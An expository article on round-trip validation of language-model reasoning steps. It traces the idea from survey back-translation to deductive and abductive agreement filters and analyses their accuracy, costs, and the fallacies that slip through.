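# Round-trip validation of language-model reasoning steps: what it catches and what it misses

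## Reasoning steps, validity and the idea of a round trip

Round-trip validation checks text from a language model by running the task in the opposite direction and seeing whether the original material comes back. Suppose a model has drawn a conclusion from two statements. A round-trip check hides one of them, has a model reconstruct it from the conclusion and the other statement, and accepts the conclusion only if the reconstruction matches the original closely enough. Researchers use such checks to filter machine-written reasoning when there is too much for anyone to read line by line. Survey researchers were already using the same idea to check translations in the 1960s.

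### Chains of steps and how errors travel

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of each token depends on the prompt and on every token before it. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) writes the probability of a whole output as the product of the terms P(y_t | y_<t, x), where x is the prompt, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is the output tokens before it.

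Models answer many questions better when they first write out intermediate statements, a practice called chain-of-thought prompting. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a parking lot that holds three cars when two more arrive. The model writes that there are three cars, that two more arrive, and that 3 + 2 = 5, instead of answering "5" at once. A step is one inference in such a chain, from stated premises to a new statement.

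Each step, including any mistake in it, becomes input for the steps after it. If the model had written that three more cars arrived, it would have gone on to 3 + 3 = 6, which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number. A simple estimate of how often a chain succeeds assumes that every step has the same probability p of being correct, independently of the others, and that nothing repairs a mistake. A chain of t steps then succeeds with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive from this that the success rate falls to a level s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. The chance of a flawless chain drops below one half at 69 steps if each step is 99% accurate, and at seven steps if each is 90% accurate.

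Real models do both better and worse than this formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and had them keep a running total as they received new words. They then altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, beyond any loss caused by the length of the text. So one mistake can make the next more likely, which lowers accuracy below p^t. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect.

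Models can also recover from a corrupted step, especially on easy problems. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took chains that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, cut the text off there and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, the corruption led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school arithmetic, 22.3% on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. The arithmetic problems had received a different kind of corruption from the other two sets, but difficulty mattered far more than the kind of corruption. When Jia and Mu applied the same kind of textual corruption to the arithmetic problems as to the other sets, it led to wrong answers on only 6.5% of them.

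A much larger effect appears in competition mathematics. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's own correct write-up of a solution, deleted the sentences that gave the answer away, changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever else it appeared, and planted the result as the first step of a new attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 94.8% when the planted text was correct and 28.5% when it was not. Qwen3-8B fell from 71.4% to 37.0%. Jia and Mu found the same DeepSeek model comparatively resistant, so the larger effect probably comes from the harder problems and from the planted step, which was a whole solution with a wrong number in it. These are all small open models, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. The mechanism is still general. A bad step does not always spoil what follows, but it does so most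 often on the problems where help is most needed.

### Valid, sound and merely plausible

Filtering out bad steps requires a definition of a bad step. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses a practical one in its instructions to models: a step is erroneous if the problem statement and the earlier verified steps are not enough to justify it. In logic, this definition splits into separate questions, as the following step illustrates.

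- Premise: Every bus on route 7 stops at the museum.
- Premise: This bus is on route 7.
- Conclusion: This bus stops at the museum.

A premise is a statement that the step starts from. A step is valid when its premises entail its conclusion, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if all the premises are true. The bus step is valid. If the night buses on route 7 skipped the museum, the first premise would be false, but the step would still be valid, because validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion. It would no longer be sound, because a sound step must be valid and have only true premises.

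If the conclusion were instead "This bus has tourists on it", the step would be merely plausible. The conclusion may well be true, but the step is invalid because the premises don't rule out an empty bus. Such steps are hard to catch when checking a chain, because a reader who compares the conclusion with general knowledge will find nothing wrong with it.

The same sentences show the difference between deduction and abduction. A deductive step draws a conclusion from premises, as the original bus step does. An abductive step starts from a conclusion and the available premises and proposes a missing premise. Given the rule about route 7 and the observation that this bus stops at the museum, a reasonable proposal is that this bus is on route 7. This is a guess, since route 12 may also stop there, but it is a good one because the observation follows deductively from it and the rule. The observation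 would also follow from other guesses, such as "This is the route 7 bus to the harbour", and having several possible answers causes problems for round-trip checks.

### The check itself

A round-trip check on the bus step has three parts. In the forward pass, which is the generation under test, a model produces "This bus stops at the museum" from the two premises. In the reverse pass, a model receives the conclusion and the rule about route 7, and has to supply the missing second premise. Suppose it produces "This is a route 7 bus." The third part is a measure of whether this matches the hidden premise, "This bus is on route 7." Word overlap would count five shared words out of six. An entailment model, a classifier that estimates whether one sentence follows from another, would probably find that each follows from the other. A stricter version repeats the check with the rule hidden instead.

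If the step under test is abductive, the directions swap. The forward pass proposes a premise, the reverse pass deduces a conclusion from it, and the deduced conclusion is compared with the original one. Either way, the original material serves as the answer key, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

Round-trip validation differs from majority voting, another popular way to get more reliable answers from a model without an answer key. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced as self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times with some randomness (40 times in their experiments), and the most frequent final answer wins. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% in 2022. All 40 runs go from question to answer, and none involves hiding a premise and trying to recover it.

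The difference matters for errors that a model makes consistently. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) treats voting as a Monte Carlo estimate, which uses repeated random sampling, of how the model's answers to a question are distributed. More samples sharpen the estimate but do not change the distribution. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) shows that when each sample is either right or wrong, the probability of a correct majority tends to 1 as votes accumulate if a single sample is right more than half the time, and to 0 if it is right less than half the time. With 41 votes, the majority is correct about 90% of the time for a model that is right 60% of the time, but only about 10% of the time for a model that is right 40% of the time. A reverse pass gives the model a different task, so it might expose a mistake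 that the model makes on every forward run. It can also check a single step, whereas voting needs final answers that one can match and count.

A round-trip check can accept an invalid step (a false acceptance) or reject a valid one (a false rejection). False acceptances can happen because the reverse pass recovers the premises of some invalid steps. A false rejection would occur if the reverse pass on the bus step produced "The driver is working route 7 today" and a strict comparison rejected the step because this differs from the original premise. A looser comparison would accept this step, but it would also accept more invalid ones.

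False rejections matter because a solution usually needs several steps that all pass the filter. Suppose 40 of every 100 generated steps are valid, and the filter keeps 80% of the valid steps and 20% of the invalid ones. It keeps 32 valid steps and 12 invalid ones, so the valid share rises from 40% to 73%. But if a problem's only solution needs four particular steps, and rejections are independent, all four pass with probability 0.8^4, or about 41%. For such problems, coverage, the share of problems on which a system still finds what it was looking for after filtering, falls by more than half. Sampling several versions of each step recovers some of the loss, since a second wording may pass where the first failed, but each extra sample is also another chance for a false acceptance.

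### From questionnaires to reasoning steps

The oldest form of the check is back-translation, which means translating a translation back into the original language. *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires* (Coulthard, 2013) describes an early case from 1963. Fink, a researcher preparing a survey in Laos, could find nobody to translate from English into Lao, so had the text translated through Thai and then back by the same route to see what had changed. The psychologist Richard Brislin turned the practice into a method. In his study *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (Brislin, 1970), 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam, who spoke ten languages between them, translated or back-translated a set of essays. In Brislin's procedure, one bilingual translates a text and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back.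 If the back-translation is identical to the original, this suggests that the translation is equivalent to the original.

Brislin meant "suggests" as a hedge. According to Coulthard, Brislin listed reasons why a back-translation that matches the original might prove nothing: the two translators might share a habit of pairing words that are not equivalent, or the second might make sense of a poor translation and silently correct it. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, added the opposite failure, in which an incompetent back-translator renders a perfect translation badly. The first two failures are false acceptances, and the third is a false rejection. Back-translation was attractive because whoever compares the two English texts does not need to know the other language.

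Their own evidence for the method is modest but real. Translators put parts of a helicopter maintenance manual into Vietnamese, and Sinaiko and Brislin picked three translations of differing quality, judging by the number of errors in the back-translations. Groups of Vietnamese airmen then answered ten questions on the text, and their average scores of 6.1, 4.3 and 2.6 followed the order that the error counts had predicted. This was an easy test, because the translations were chosen to differ widely in quality, and later work has been more critical. Coulthard had a draft questionnaire back-translated and found that this exposed no problem the two expert translators had not already discussed, and missed many that they had. Behr, in *Assessing the use of back translation*, calls the method controversial. Lay users of machine translation came up with the same test independently, but Somers (2005),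 in *Round-Trip Translation*, found it a poor predictor of quality.

Machine translation researchers also used back-translation to create extra training data, and this use inspired the first influential round-trip filter for language models. In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Alberti, Andor and colleagues (2019) wanted to produce millions of question-answer pairs without paying people to write them. One model picked a likely answer from a passage, such as "1903" from a text on baseball's first modern World Series. A second model wrote a question to fit that answer, such as "When did the Red Sox first go to the World Series?" A third model was given the passage and the question, but not the chosen answer, and answered the question. The researchers kept the pair only if the two answers matched.

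Alberti and colleagues ran two versions of this pipeline on 8 million passages, one of which kept 2.4 million pairs and the other 3.2 million. They also checked a small sample by hand and found that 39% of 46 kept pairs were correct, against 16% of 44 discarded ones, so most of the pairs that passed the filter were still wrong. If these small samples are representative, the filter raised the share of correct pairs from about a quarter to 39%, but discarded roughly two fifths to a half of all the correct pairs. Models trained on the filtered pairs still did better than models trained on unfiltered ones. Alberti and colleagues offered only a speculative sketch of why the check helps.

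Training data can tolerate an error rate like that, because a model learns from the average of many examples. Errors in a chain of reasoning don't average out, so a single invalid step accepted early on can undermine every later step that depends on it.

*Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) applied the filter to a newer model, GPT-4, which wrote a question and answer and then tried the question again with the answer removed. GPT-4 filled roles that Alberti and colleagues had divided among three models, so the same mistake can more easily appear in both directions. *Natural Language Deduction with Incomplete Information* (Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues, 2022) had already applied the check to reasoning steps, using a deductive and an abductive model to test each other's output. Reasoning steps are harder to compare than answers copied from a passage, such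 as dates, which either match or do not. A missing premise is a whole sentence that a model can word in many ways, and often more than one premise would work.

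## How a round-trip filter works on single steps

Sprague and colleagues built their filter for a task that practically invites bad steps. A system receives a goal statement and the premises that prove it, except that the researchers have taken one premise away. The system has to work out what is missing and show how the goal then follows. Suppose the goal is "This bus has a ramp" and two premises remain:

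- Every bus on route 7 stops at the museum.
- Every bus that stops at the museum has a ramp.

The missing premise is "This bus is on route 7." Deduction alone cannot find it, since neither rule mentions this bus, and the purely deductive system in the experiments recovered no missing premises. A system has to guess, but a language model can guess anything, including the goal itself. Assuming that this bus has a ramp always proves that it has one. Sprague and colleagues saw no easy way to rule out guessing the goal, so they measured whether a system recovered the particular premise they had removed, and they rated a sample of its steps by hand.

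The proofs came from two collections. EntailmentBank covers elementary science and includes every intermediate step. The first two authors wrote the other collection, *Everyday Norms: Why Not?*, for the study. Its 100 proofs are about whether an action is appropriate in a given situation. They average 4.71 steps, compared with 4.26 in EntailmentBank, and contain fewer trivial premises that a model can skip, such as "Green is a color".

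### Two models and a search from both ends

The system has two step models, both based on the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model. The deductive model takes two premises and generates a conclusion. The abductive model takes a conclusion and one premise and generates the other premise. Each step in the EntailmentBank training data helps train both models. If premises x1 and x2 lead to conclusion c, the deductive model learns to produce c from x1 and x2, while the abductive model learns to produce x2 from x1 and c, and x1 from x2 and c. The deductive model came from *Natural Language Deduction through Search over Statement Compositions* (Bostrom, Sprague and colleagues, 2022), which reports 2,762 training steps in EntailmentBank, a small amount of data by current standards.

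An abductive step usually has many acceptable answers, some more general than others, so the system samples up to 40 proposals for each one, compared with up to 10 conclusions for each deductive step. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, divides abduction into generating hypotheses and selecting among them. Here, the abductive model only generates hypotheses, and the round-trip filter does much of the selecting. The survey mentions simplicity, coherence and predictive power as possible grounds for selection, but the filter checks only whether the round trip reproduces the original conclusion.

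The search works forward from the premises and backward from the goal at the same time. It keeps one queue of premise pairs it might combine and another of goal-and-premise pairs it might work back from. A trained scoring model ranks each queue. In every round, the system takes the top pair from each queue, generates candidates, filters them, and forms new pairs from those that pass. In the bus example, a forward step could combine the two rules into "Every bus on route 7 has a ramp." A backward step could then use this new rule and the goal to propose "This bus is on route 7."

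The system can use conclusions from forward steps in backward steps, but it never uses proposals from backward steps in forward ones. Otherwise it could invent a premise to fit the goal, deduce the goal from it and count that as progress. Two simple filters also remove duplicates and stop the system from combining a statement with something it has just derived from that statement.

### The two agreement checks

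Sprague and colleagues call their check on the abductive model's proposals Deductive Agreement. If the abductive model proposes x' from conclusion c and premise x, the deductive model must generate a conclusion close enough to c from x and x'. Here the deductive model would receive "Every bus on route 7 has a ramp" and "This bus is on route 7", and should generate something like "This bus has a ramp." If the abductive model had proposed "This bus is at the depot", the deductive model would have no good way to conclude that the bus has a ramp, so the proposal would probably fail.

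Abductive Agreement checks conclusions from the deductive model. It uses the stricter test, which hides each premise in turn, so the abductive model must recover x2 from x1 and the conclusion c, and x1 from x2 and c. If each recovery independently succeeds 80% of the time on a valid step, only 64% of valid steps pass.

Language models also tend to be weaker in the abductive direction. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models generally did worse on abduction than on deduction. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) gave recent models short stories with a gap in the middle. Average accuracy was 84.5% when the models picked the better of the supplied explanations and 38.2% when they had to write one themselves. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since a sensible written explanation would count as wrong if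 it didn't match the reference answer. Abductive Agreement has the same problem, because a different premise that would also have led to the conclusion counts against a good step.

This regeneration takes computing time. In a full round, the system generates up to 10 conclusions and 40 proposals. If each comparison needs one reverse generation, checking them takes 20 abductive and 40 deductive generations, which is more than it takes to produce the candidates. The largest searches ran for 25 rounds and took one to two minutes per problem on average. Sprague and colleagues point out that the filter also saves some time, because the search doesn't explore what follows from a rejected step.

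### Deciding whether the original came back

Each check ends by comparing two sentences. The comparison measure combines a word-overlap score, r, with an entailment score, e, by taking their harmonic mean:

E = 2re / (r + e)

The overlap score is ROUGE-1, a standard measure from research on automatic summaries. It is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two sentences. The entailment score is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that the generated sentence entails the original. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a pair needs a reasonable score on both.

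Suppose the original premise is "Cats have no wings" and the reverse pass produces "Felines lack wings". The sentences share one word out of three and four, so r = 2/7, or about 0.29. If the entailment model recognizes that they mean the same thing and gives e = 0.98, the result is 2 × 0.29 × 0.98 / (0.29 + 0.98), or about 0.44. Sprague and colleagues counted a missing premise as recovered only at 0.7 or above, so this perfect paraphrase fails. No entailment score could have saved it. Even with e = 1, a pair needs a word overlap of at least 0.54 to reach 0.7. (They used the same measure inside the two agreement checks but give no numbers for those thresholds.)

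Word overlap has the opposite weakness of giving high scores to sentences that look alike but mean different things. "Cats have wings" and "Cats have no wings" share three words, which gives r = 6/7. The pair would reach 0.7 with an entailment score of just 0.59. So when a generated sentence differs from the original by one word that changes its meaning, the filter depends on the entailment model to catch the difference.

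The entailment score also runs only from the generated sentence to the original. Sprague and colleagues chose this direction because it agreed best with their judgments, and it sensibly allows a reconstruction to be more specific than the original. It can also help a bad step score well. Bostrom and colleagues describe a case where the deductive model received "Earthquake can change the earth's surface" and a definition, "In a short amount of time is similar to rapidly." It concluded "Earthquake changes the earth's surface rapidly", which does not follow because the premises contain nothing about how long the change takes.

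If Abductive Agreement hides the first premise of this step, a natural reconstruction is "Earthquakes can change the earth's surface in a short amount of time," which is the premise the step should have had. It entails the weaker premise the step did have, and with e = 0.98 the measure is about 0.79, so this half of the check would pass at a threshold of 0.7. The other half might still catch the error, because the model would have to reconstruct the oddly worded definition, and "Earthquakes happen rapidly" is a more obvious proposal. Requiring the model to recover both premises rejects more valid steps, but cases like this are a good reason to require it.

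### Shortcuts in the entailment model

An entailment model trained on labeled sentence pairs can learn to use anything that tends to accompany the label "entailed". Shared wording is the obvious candidate, because a sentence that follows from another usually repeats much of it. If the model relies on shared wording, its score repeats information already in the word-overlap score, and the harmonic mean offers much less protection than it appears to.

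Sprague and colleagues took their entailment model, a DeBERTa classifier with 350 million parameters, from Bostrom and colleagues. Bostrom and colleagues found that after training on a general set of sentence pairs, the model had a precision of 65.1% on statements from EntailmentBank searches, so about a third of the pairs it accepted were not entailments. They then trained it further on 300 hand-labelled pairs from such searches. Precision rose to 95.8%, while recall, the share of real entailments that the model accepted, fell from 80.0% to 65.7%. The human annotators agreed only moderately on where entailment ends and a further reasoning step begins.

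The model's precision of 95.8% applies only to elementary science pairs that scored at least 0.81. The round-trip filter instead puts the raw score into a harmonic mean, so a score of 0.54 is enough to reach 0.7 if the wording matches exactly. Sprague and colleagues also used the model on everyday norms, where its precision could well be lower.

Bostrom and colleagues list only a few mistakes, but these fit the idea of a wording shortcut. The model accepted "Lichens and soil are similar to being produced by breaking down rocks", which is nearly meaningless, as entailing "Lichens breaking down rocks can form soil." It also accepted the step from "A new moon will occur on june 30 when the moon orbits the earth" to "The next new moon will occur on june 30", although only the conclusion says "next". It wrongly rejected the step from "Sugar is soluble in water" to "Sugar cubes will dissolve in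 water when they are combined", which depends on the meaning of "soluble".

The clearest case is in the filtered system's output. The hidden premise was "Some birds eat nectar", and the system's best match was "birds that eat nectar eat nectar". This sentence is true whether or not any such birds exist, so it does not entail the premise. It still scored 0.72 and counted as a recovered premise. The word overlap between the two sentences is 0.6, so the entailment model must have scored the pair at about 0.9.

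A model can also recover a premise from patterns in the data, without any reasoning. Sprague and colleagues trained a T5 model to write the missing premise directly, with no proof, and it recovered 56% of the missing premises on EntailmentBank. They then trained a version that was not given the goal, which should have made the task close to impossible, and it still recovered 32%. For instance, given four facts about the sun and the earth, it correctly produced "The moon orbits the earth". The step models have less to exploit because they receive only two sentences at a time. But the abductive model was trained on the same collection, and whenever it can recover a premise without using the conclusion, its success doesn't show whether the conclusion was good.

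### What human raters found

To see whether the filter improved the steps, Sprague and colleagues labelled 200 steps in total from the system with the filter and the same system without it. Half came from anywhere in the search, and half came from the top-ranked proof in cases where the system had recovered the missing premise. A step counted as valid if the proposed premise was true and the conclusion followed from it. Steps with a true premise but a conclusion that did not follow from it had a separate label, and ties counted as invalid. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

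The share of valid steps across the search rose from 40.4% without the filter to 72.5% with it. In top-ranked proofs it rose from 52.8% to 87.0%. These are large improvements, but the samples are small. Sprague and colleagues say they used 50 steps for each percentage, but none of the four equals a whole number of steps out of 50. The two figures for the whole search, along with their breakdowns, fit samples of 47 and 40. The filter almost certainly helped, but with samples of that size, a 95% confidence interval for the improvement across the search runs from about 12 to about 52 percentage points.

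The filter raised the odds that a step was valid from 0.68 (40.4 to 59.6) to 2.64 (72.5 to 27.5). By Bayes' rule, a filter multiplies these odds by the probability that a valid step passes divided by the probability that an invalid step passes. Valid steps were therefore roughly 3.9 times as likely to pass as invalid ones (2.64 / 0.68), though with such small samples the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to almost 10.

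Sampling error aside, 3.9 is only an approximation, because the two groups of steps came from different searches. When the filter removes a bad statement early on, the system never builds on it. Bostrom and colleagues saw one bad statement lead to another in their own deductive system. It had produced "Offspring will inherit a scar on both knees except not both knees", and after combining this with another premise it concluded "Parents will inherit a scar on both knees." Such errors were uncommon except where the premises were already bad. So part of the improvement probably comes from giving the models better statements to build on, and 3.9 may overstate the filter's power on any single step.

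Differences in step validity compound over a whole proof. If errors are independent, a chain of four steps from the unfiltered search is entirely valid with probability 0.404^4, or about 3%. With the filter, the probability is 0.725^4, or about 28%. Real errors tend to cluster, as in the scarred-knees example, which leaves more chains free of errors than independence would predict. Bostrom and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for their purely deductive system, where 82% of steps were valid without any round-trip check. They expected about 58% of its proofs to contain no errors. Their raters judged a different kind of step by a different standard, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that deducing from stated premises was easier than guessing missing ones, and that most of the bad steps came from the guessing.

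The evaluation is also partly circular, because raters could call a step valid only if they agreed that the conclusion followed from the proposed premise, which is also what Deductive Agreement tests. This isn't a fatal problem, since the raters were people who could disagree with the model. The improvement also doesn't come only from removing true premises that led nowhere, since those made up just 6.4% of the unfiltered steps. But the definition of validity is written for abductive steps, so the ratings provide little evidence of how well Abductive Agreement works on deductions. Sprague and colleagues also rated the steps themselves and do not mention hiding which system produced each one, a precaution Bostrom and colleagues had taken.

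Their automatic proof score has a more serious version of this problem. They compute the score by regenerating each step's conclusion with the deductive model, using the entailment model to check whether the new conclusion entails the old one, and averaging the results over the proof. With the filter, the average rose from 50% to 80% on EntailmentBank and from 29% to 83% on Everyday Norms. But proposals had to pass almost the same test to survive the filter, so a filtered system would score well even if the test had little to do with validity. Sprague and colleagues also used the score to choose the top-ranked proofs, so even the "unfiltered" top proofs had gone through a mild form of round-trip selection. This may help to explain why 52.8% of their steps were valid, against 40.4% in the search as a whole.

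### What the filter cost

The filter threw away many good proofs along with the bad ones. Coverage, here the share of missing premises that the system recovered, fell on full proofs from 39% to 14% on EntailmentBank, and from 13% to 2% on Everyday Norms. Sprague and colleagues also cut the proofs into pieces of different depths, where depth is the number of levels between the premises and the goal:

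| Depth | EntailmentBank, no filter | EntailmentBank, filter | Everyday Norms, no filter | Everyday Norms, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 53% | 58% | 30% |
| 2 | 46% | 20% | 16% | 3% |
| 3 | 28% | 10% | 11% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 8% | 14% | 2% |
| Full proofs | 39% | 14% | 13% | 2% |

Problems of depth 1 need only one abductive step. On EntailmentBank, the filtered system solved 70% as many of these as the unfiltered system, 43% as many at depth 2, and 32% as many at depth 4. Deeper proofs need more steps to pass the filters, and sampling 40 proposals did not make up for the rejections. In one failed search, the filters removed most of what the models had generated.

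These numbers overstate the loss a little, because some of the premises counted as recovered weren't. Three of the researchers checked 100 apparent recoveries and confirmed 82% of those from the filtered system but only 68% of those from the unfiltered one. If these rates apply to full proofs on EntailmentBank, the real drop was from about 27% to 11%. The comparison measure also missed some real recoveries. One filtered search produced "If a person damages someone else, then that person should not have done that" for the hidden premise "You should not do something that harms someone else". The entailment score was only 0.57, so the search counted as a failure.

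Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what the proofs are for. On 100 EntailmentBank problems, the unfiltered system finds 39 proofs and the filtered system finds 14. If every proof has four steps, with independent errors at the rates for top-ranked proofs, about 3 of the unfiltered proofs and about 8 of the filtered ones are valid throughout. The filter therefore produces more valid proofs and far fewer invalid ones. On Everyday Norms, the same calculation gives about one fully valid proof per 100 problems with or without the filter, so the only benefit is that a user has 2 proofs to look through instead of 13.

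### Errors that passed

Sprague and colleagues describe three kinds of error in the filtered system. The first is underspecification, where the proposed premise leaves out something that the conclusion needs. Given the premise "A reptile does not have fur" and the goal "Animals in the taxonomic groups bird and reptile do not have fur," the system proposed "Birds do not have fur", and the filter accepted it. The goal does not strictly follow, because neither premise mentions taxonomic groups. A stricter threshold might have caught the error, but Sprague and colleagues concede that it isn't obvious what the right proposal would have been.

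False statements can also carry forward, because neither check tests for truth. In one example, the system was working back from "Grass and a cow are both a kind of plant", with "A plant is a kind of living thing" as its premise. It proposed "Grass and a cow are both living things." The proposal is true and sounds reasonable, but any proof that includes this step also includes the claim that a cow is a plant. A missing premise should also help support that claim, but the proposal follows from it instead.

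The third problem arises when the premise already contains the conclusion. In one example, the premise described a substance that reflects light well, conducts electricity and has a high melting point, and the conclusion was "The substance has high melting point." The abductive model still had to propose something, so it restated the rest of the premise: "The substance is highly reflective and able to conduct electricity." The deductive model can derive the melting point from the original premise alone, so it would recover the conclusion whatever the proposal was. Sprague and colleagues suggest not pairing a conclusion with a premise that already entails it, though they did not try this. The bird and cow examples have no such simple fix, for logical reasons that apply beyond this system.

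### Later work

The same group changed its approach the following year. In *Deductive Additivity for Planning of Natural Language Proofs*, Sprague, Bostrom and colleagues (2023) looked for a faster way to choose which premises to combine. They used embeddings, which represent each sentence as a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings are close together. They proposed that the sum of two premises' embeddings might be close to the embedding of the conclusion. An embedding has deductive additivity if this sum is closer to a conclusion that follows from the premises than to any statement that does not. Closeness here means cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and is 1 when they point the same way.

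This system only searched forward, with all the premises available, so it had no abductive model. It kept a check called Deduction Agreement, but despite the name this is no longer a round trip, because no second model has to recover the original input. The check adds the embeddings of the two premises, compares the sum with the embedding of the generated conclusion, and discards the step if the similarity is too low. It also keeps a running average of the similarity scores, which eventually eliminates a line of reasoning with many weak steps. This takes much less compute than generating text in reverse.

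Embedding similarity may not separate good steps from bad ones well. With embeddings from OpenAI's GPT-3, the average similarity between a conclusion and its two real premises was 0.93 on EntailmentBank. When Sprague and colleagues replaced one of the real premises with an irrelevant one, the average fell only to 0.88. That small gap makes it hard to set a threshold that rejects steps with one wrong premise but keeps the good ones. In another test, they ranked pairs of premises by how well they matched the conclusion "The store is closed." The correct pair, "If it is Sunday, the store is closed" and "It is Sunday", came tenth. The top-ranked pair combined the rule about Sundays with "I need to buy groceries." This kind of similarity seems to track what sentences are about better than what follows from them. The 2023 study did not include human ratings of step validity, so it cannot show whether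 the embedding check filtered better or worse than the round trip it replaced.

Newer language models do much better on the original task. In November 2026, Salimi and colleagues included missing-premise problems from EntailmentBank and Everyday Norms in their benchmark. Eight recent models, some small enough to run on a laptop, recovered the missing premise 78.9% of the time on average. In 2022, the T5 model that wrote premises directly had managed 56% on EntailmentBank and 21% on Everyday Norms. Much of the difference is probably real, but the figures are not strictly comparable, because a language model judged the new answers and was told to accept paraphrases, so "Felines lack wings" would presumably have passed.

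The benchmark measures how well models guess the premise without a round-trip filter, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work with models like these. Better guesses would at least mean that more of the proposals reaching the filter were valid. If 79% of proposals were valid and valid ones were still 3.9 times as likely to pass, about 94% of the accepted proposals would be valid, compared with 72.5% in 2022. But the ratio might change. A stronger deductive model should reject more proposals that lead nowhere. It may also be better at filling in what a proposal leaves out, as the T5 model apparently did with the birds and reptiles, which would let more invalid steps pass.

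## Regenerating a premise and following from it

The proposed premise that grass and a cow are both living things passed the 2022 filter, even though it follows from the claim it was supposed to support. Round-trip checks are prone to this error because a model can often regenerate a premise from a conclusion even when the conclusion does not follow from the premise.

### What the reverse pass tests

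Suppose a deductive step goes from premises x1 and x2 to a conclusion c, and Abductive Agreement hides x2. The reverse model can recover x2 by deduction only if x1 and c entail x2. This is the converse of what validity requires, which is that x1 and x2 entail c. Both conditions hold only if x2 and c are either both true or both false whenever x1 is true.

An abductive model, by contrast, is meant to propose a premise that, together with x1, entails c. If it proposed only such premises, recovering x2 exactly would prove the step valid. But a model that reliable could already distinguish premises that entail a conclusion from those that don't, so it could judge the original step without a round trip.

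Real models sometimes offer an explanation when none is available. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* gave models a rule and an observation, and asked them to choose a hypothesis, its negation or "neither" as the explanation. In one problem, the rule is that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and the observation is that some cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but that doesn't explain why they were made there. "Neither" was the right answer to half of the 216 problems, but GPT-4 chose it for none of those. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Llama-3-70B got 63% of those problems right and GPT-4 got 3%. Both are old models, and newer ones may do better. This error matters because a reverse pass that supplies consequences instead of explanations will recover the premises of some invalid steps.

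### Four steps through the filter

Some valid steps pass the check by logic alone. From "Mia is three years older than Leo" and "Leo is 10", it follows that Mia is 13, and any two of these three statements determine the third. If the check hides Leo's age, the model can recover it by subtracting 3 from 13, and if it hides the age difference, the model can subtract 10 from 13.

Most valid steps lose information. For example, "Everyone over 12 pays the full fare" and "Mia is 13" entail "Mia pays the full fare". Given the rule and the conclusion, the best guess at the hidden premise is that Mia is over 12. This doesn't entail that she is 13, so a good comparison measure will reject the step. A better reverse model wouldn't help, because the conclusion no longer contains her exact age. People often draw conclusions in order to discard such details, and a filter that requires recovering them favours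 steps that only rearrange their premises.

The filter works best on errors like arithmetic slips. If the forward pass had given Mia's age as 14, the reverse pass would give Leo's age as 11. This contradicts the original premise, so the check would reject the step.

Suppose a model is given "If it rained, the street is wet" and "The street is wet", and infers "It rained". The step is invalid, since a burst pipe could also have wet the street. Inferring A from "if A then B" and B is called affirming the consequent, or the converse error. When the check hides the second premise, the reverse pass receives the rule and "It rained", and validly deduces that the street is wet. This matches the original premise word for word, so the check accepts the invalid step.

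The stricter version of the check also hides the rule. To make the step valid, a model should generate the premise "If the street is wet, it rained", which reveals the mistake. But this sentence contains the same seven words as the original rule, and the word-overlap score ignores word order, so only the entailment model can detect the reversal.

### Conclusions that claim too much

A hasty generalization, which draws a general conclusion from too few cases, passes in much the same way:

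- Premise: These three apples are from the crate.
- Premise: These three apples are rotten.
- Conclusion: Every apple from the crate is rotten.

If the check hides the second premise, the reverse pass can deduce it from the other two statements. If it hides the first, "These three apples are from the crate" is a natural guess. The premises are easier to recover because the conclusion is stronger than they support.

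Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on even simpler invalid inferences, such as "It is raining. Therefore, it is raining and it is cold." The conclusion contains the premise, so any model can recover it. Another inference goes from "It must be raining or snowing" to "It must be raining". A reverse pass could repeat this conclusion as the premise, and the 2022 measure would give it up to 0.89 because it entails the original premise and shares four words with it.

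Round-trip validation also misses denying the antecedent, which is inferring "not B" from "if A then B" and "not A". Given the rule about rain and "It did not rain", a model wrongly infers that the street is not wet. The reverse pass then validly deduces from the rule and the dry street that it did not rain.

### Good steps that depend on a guess

In the textbook example of a valid step, "Socrates is mortal" follows from "All humans are mortal" and "Socrates is human". The step passes only if the model can work backward from the rule and "Socrates is mortal" to "Socrates is human". That premise does not follow from them, because a mortal Socrates could be a horse. The model has to guess it from the wording of the rule and perhaps from what it has read about Socrates.

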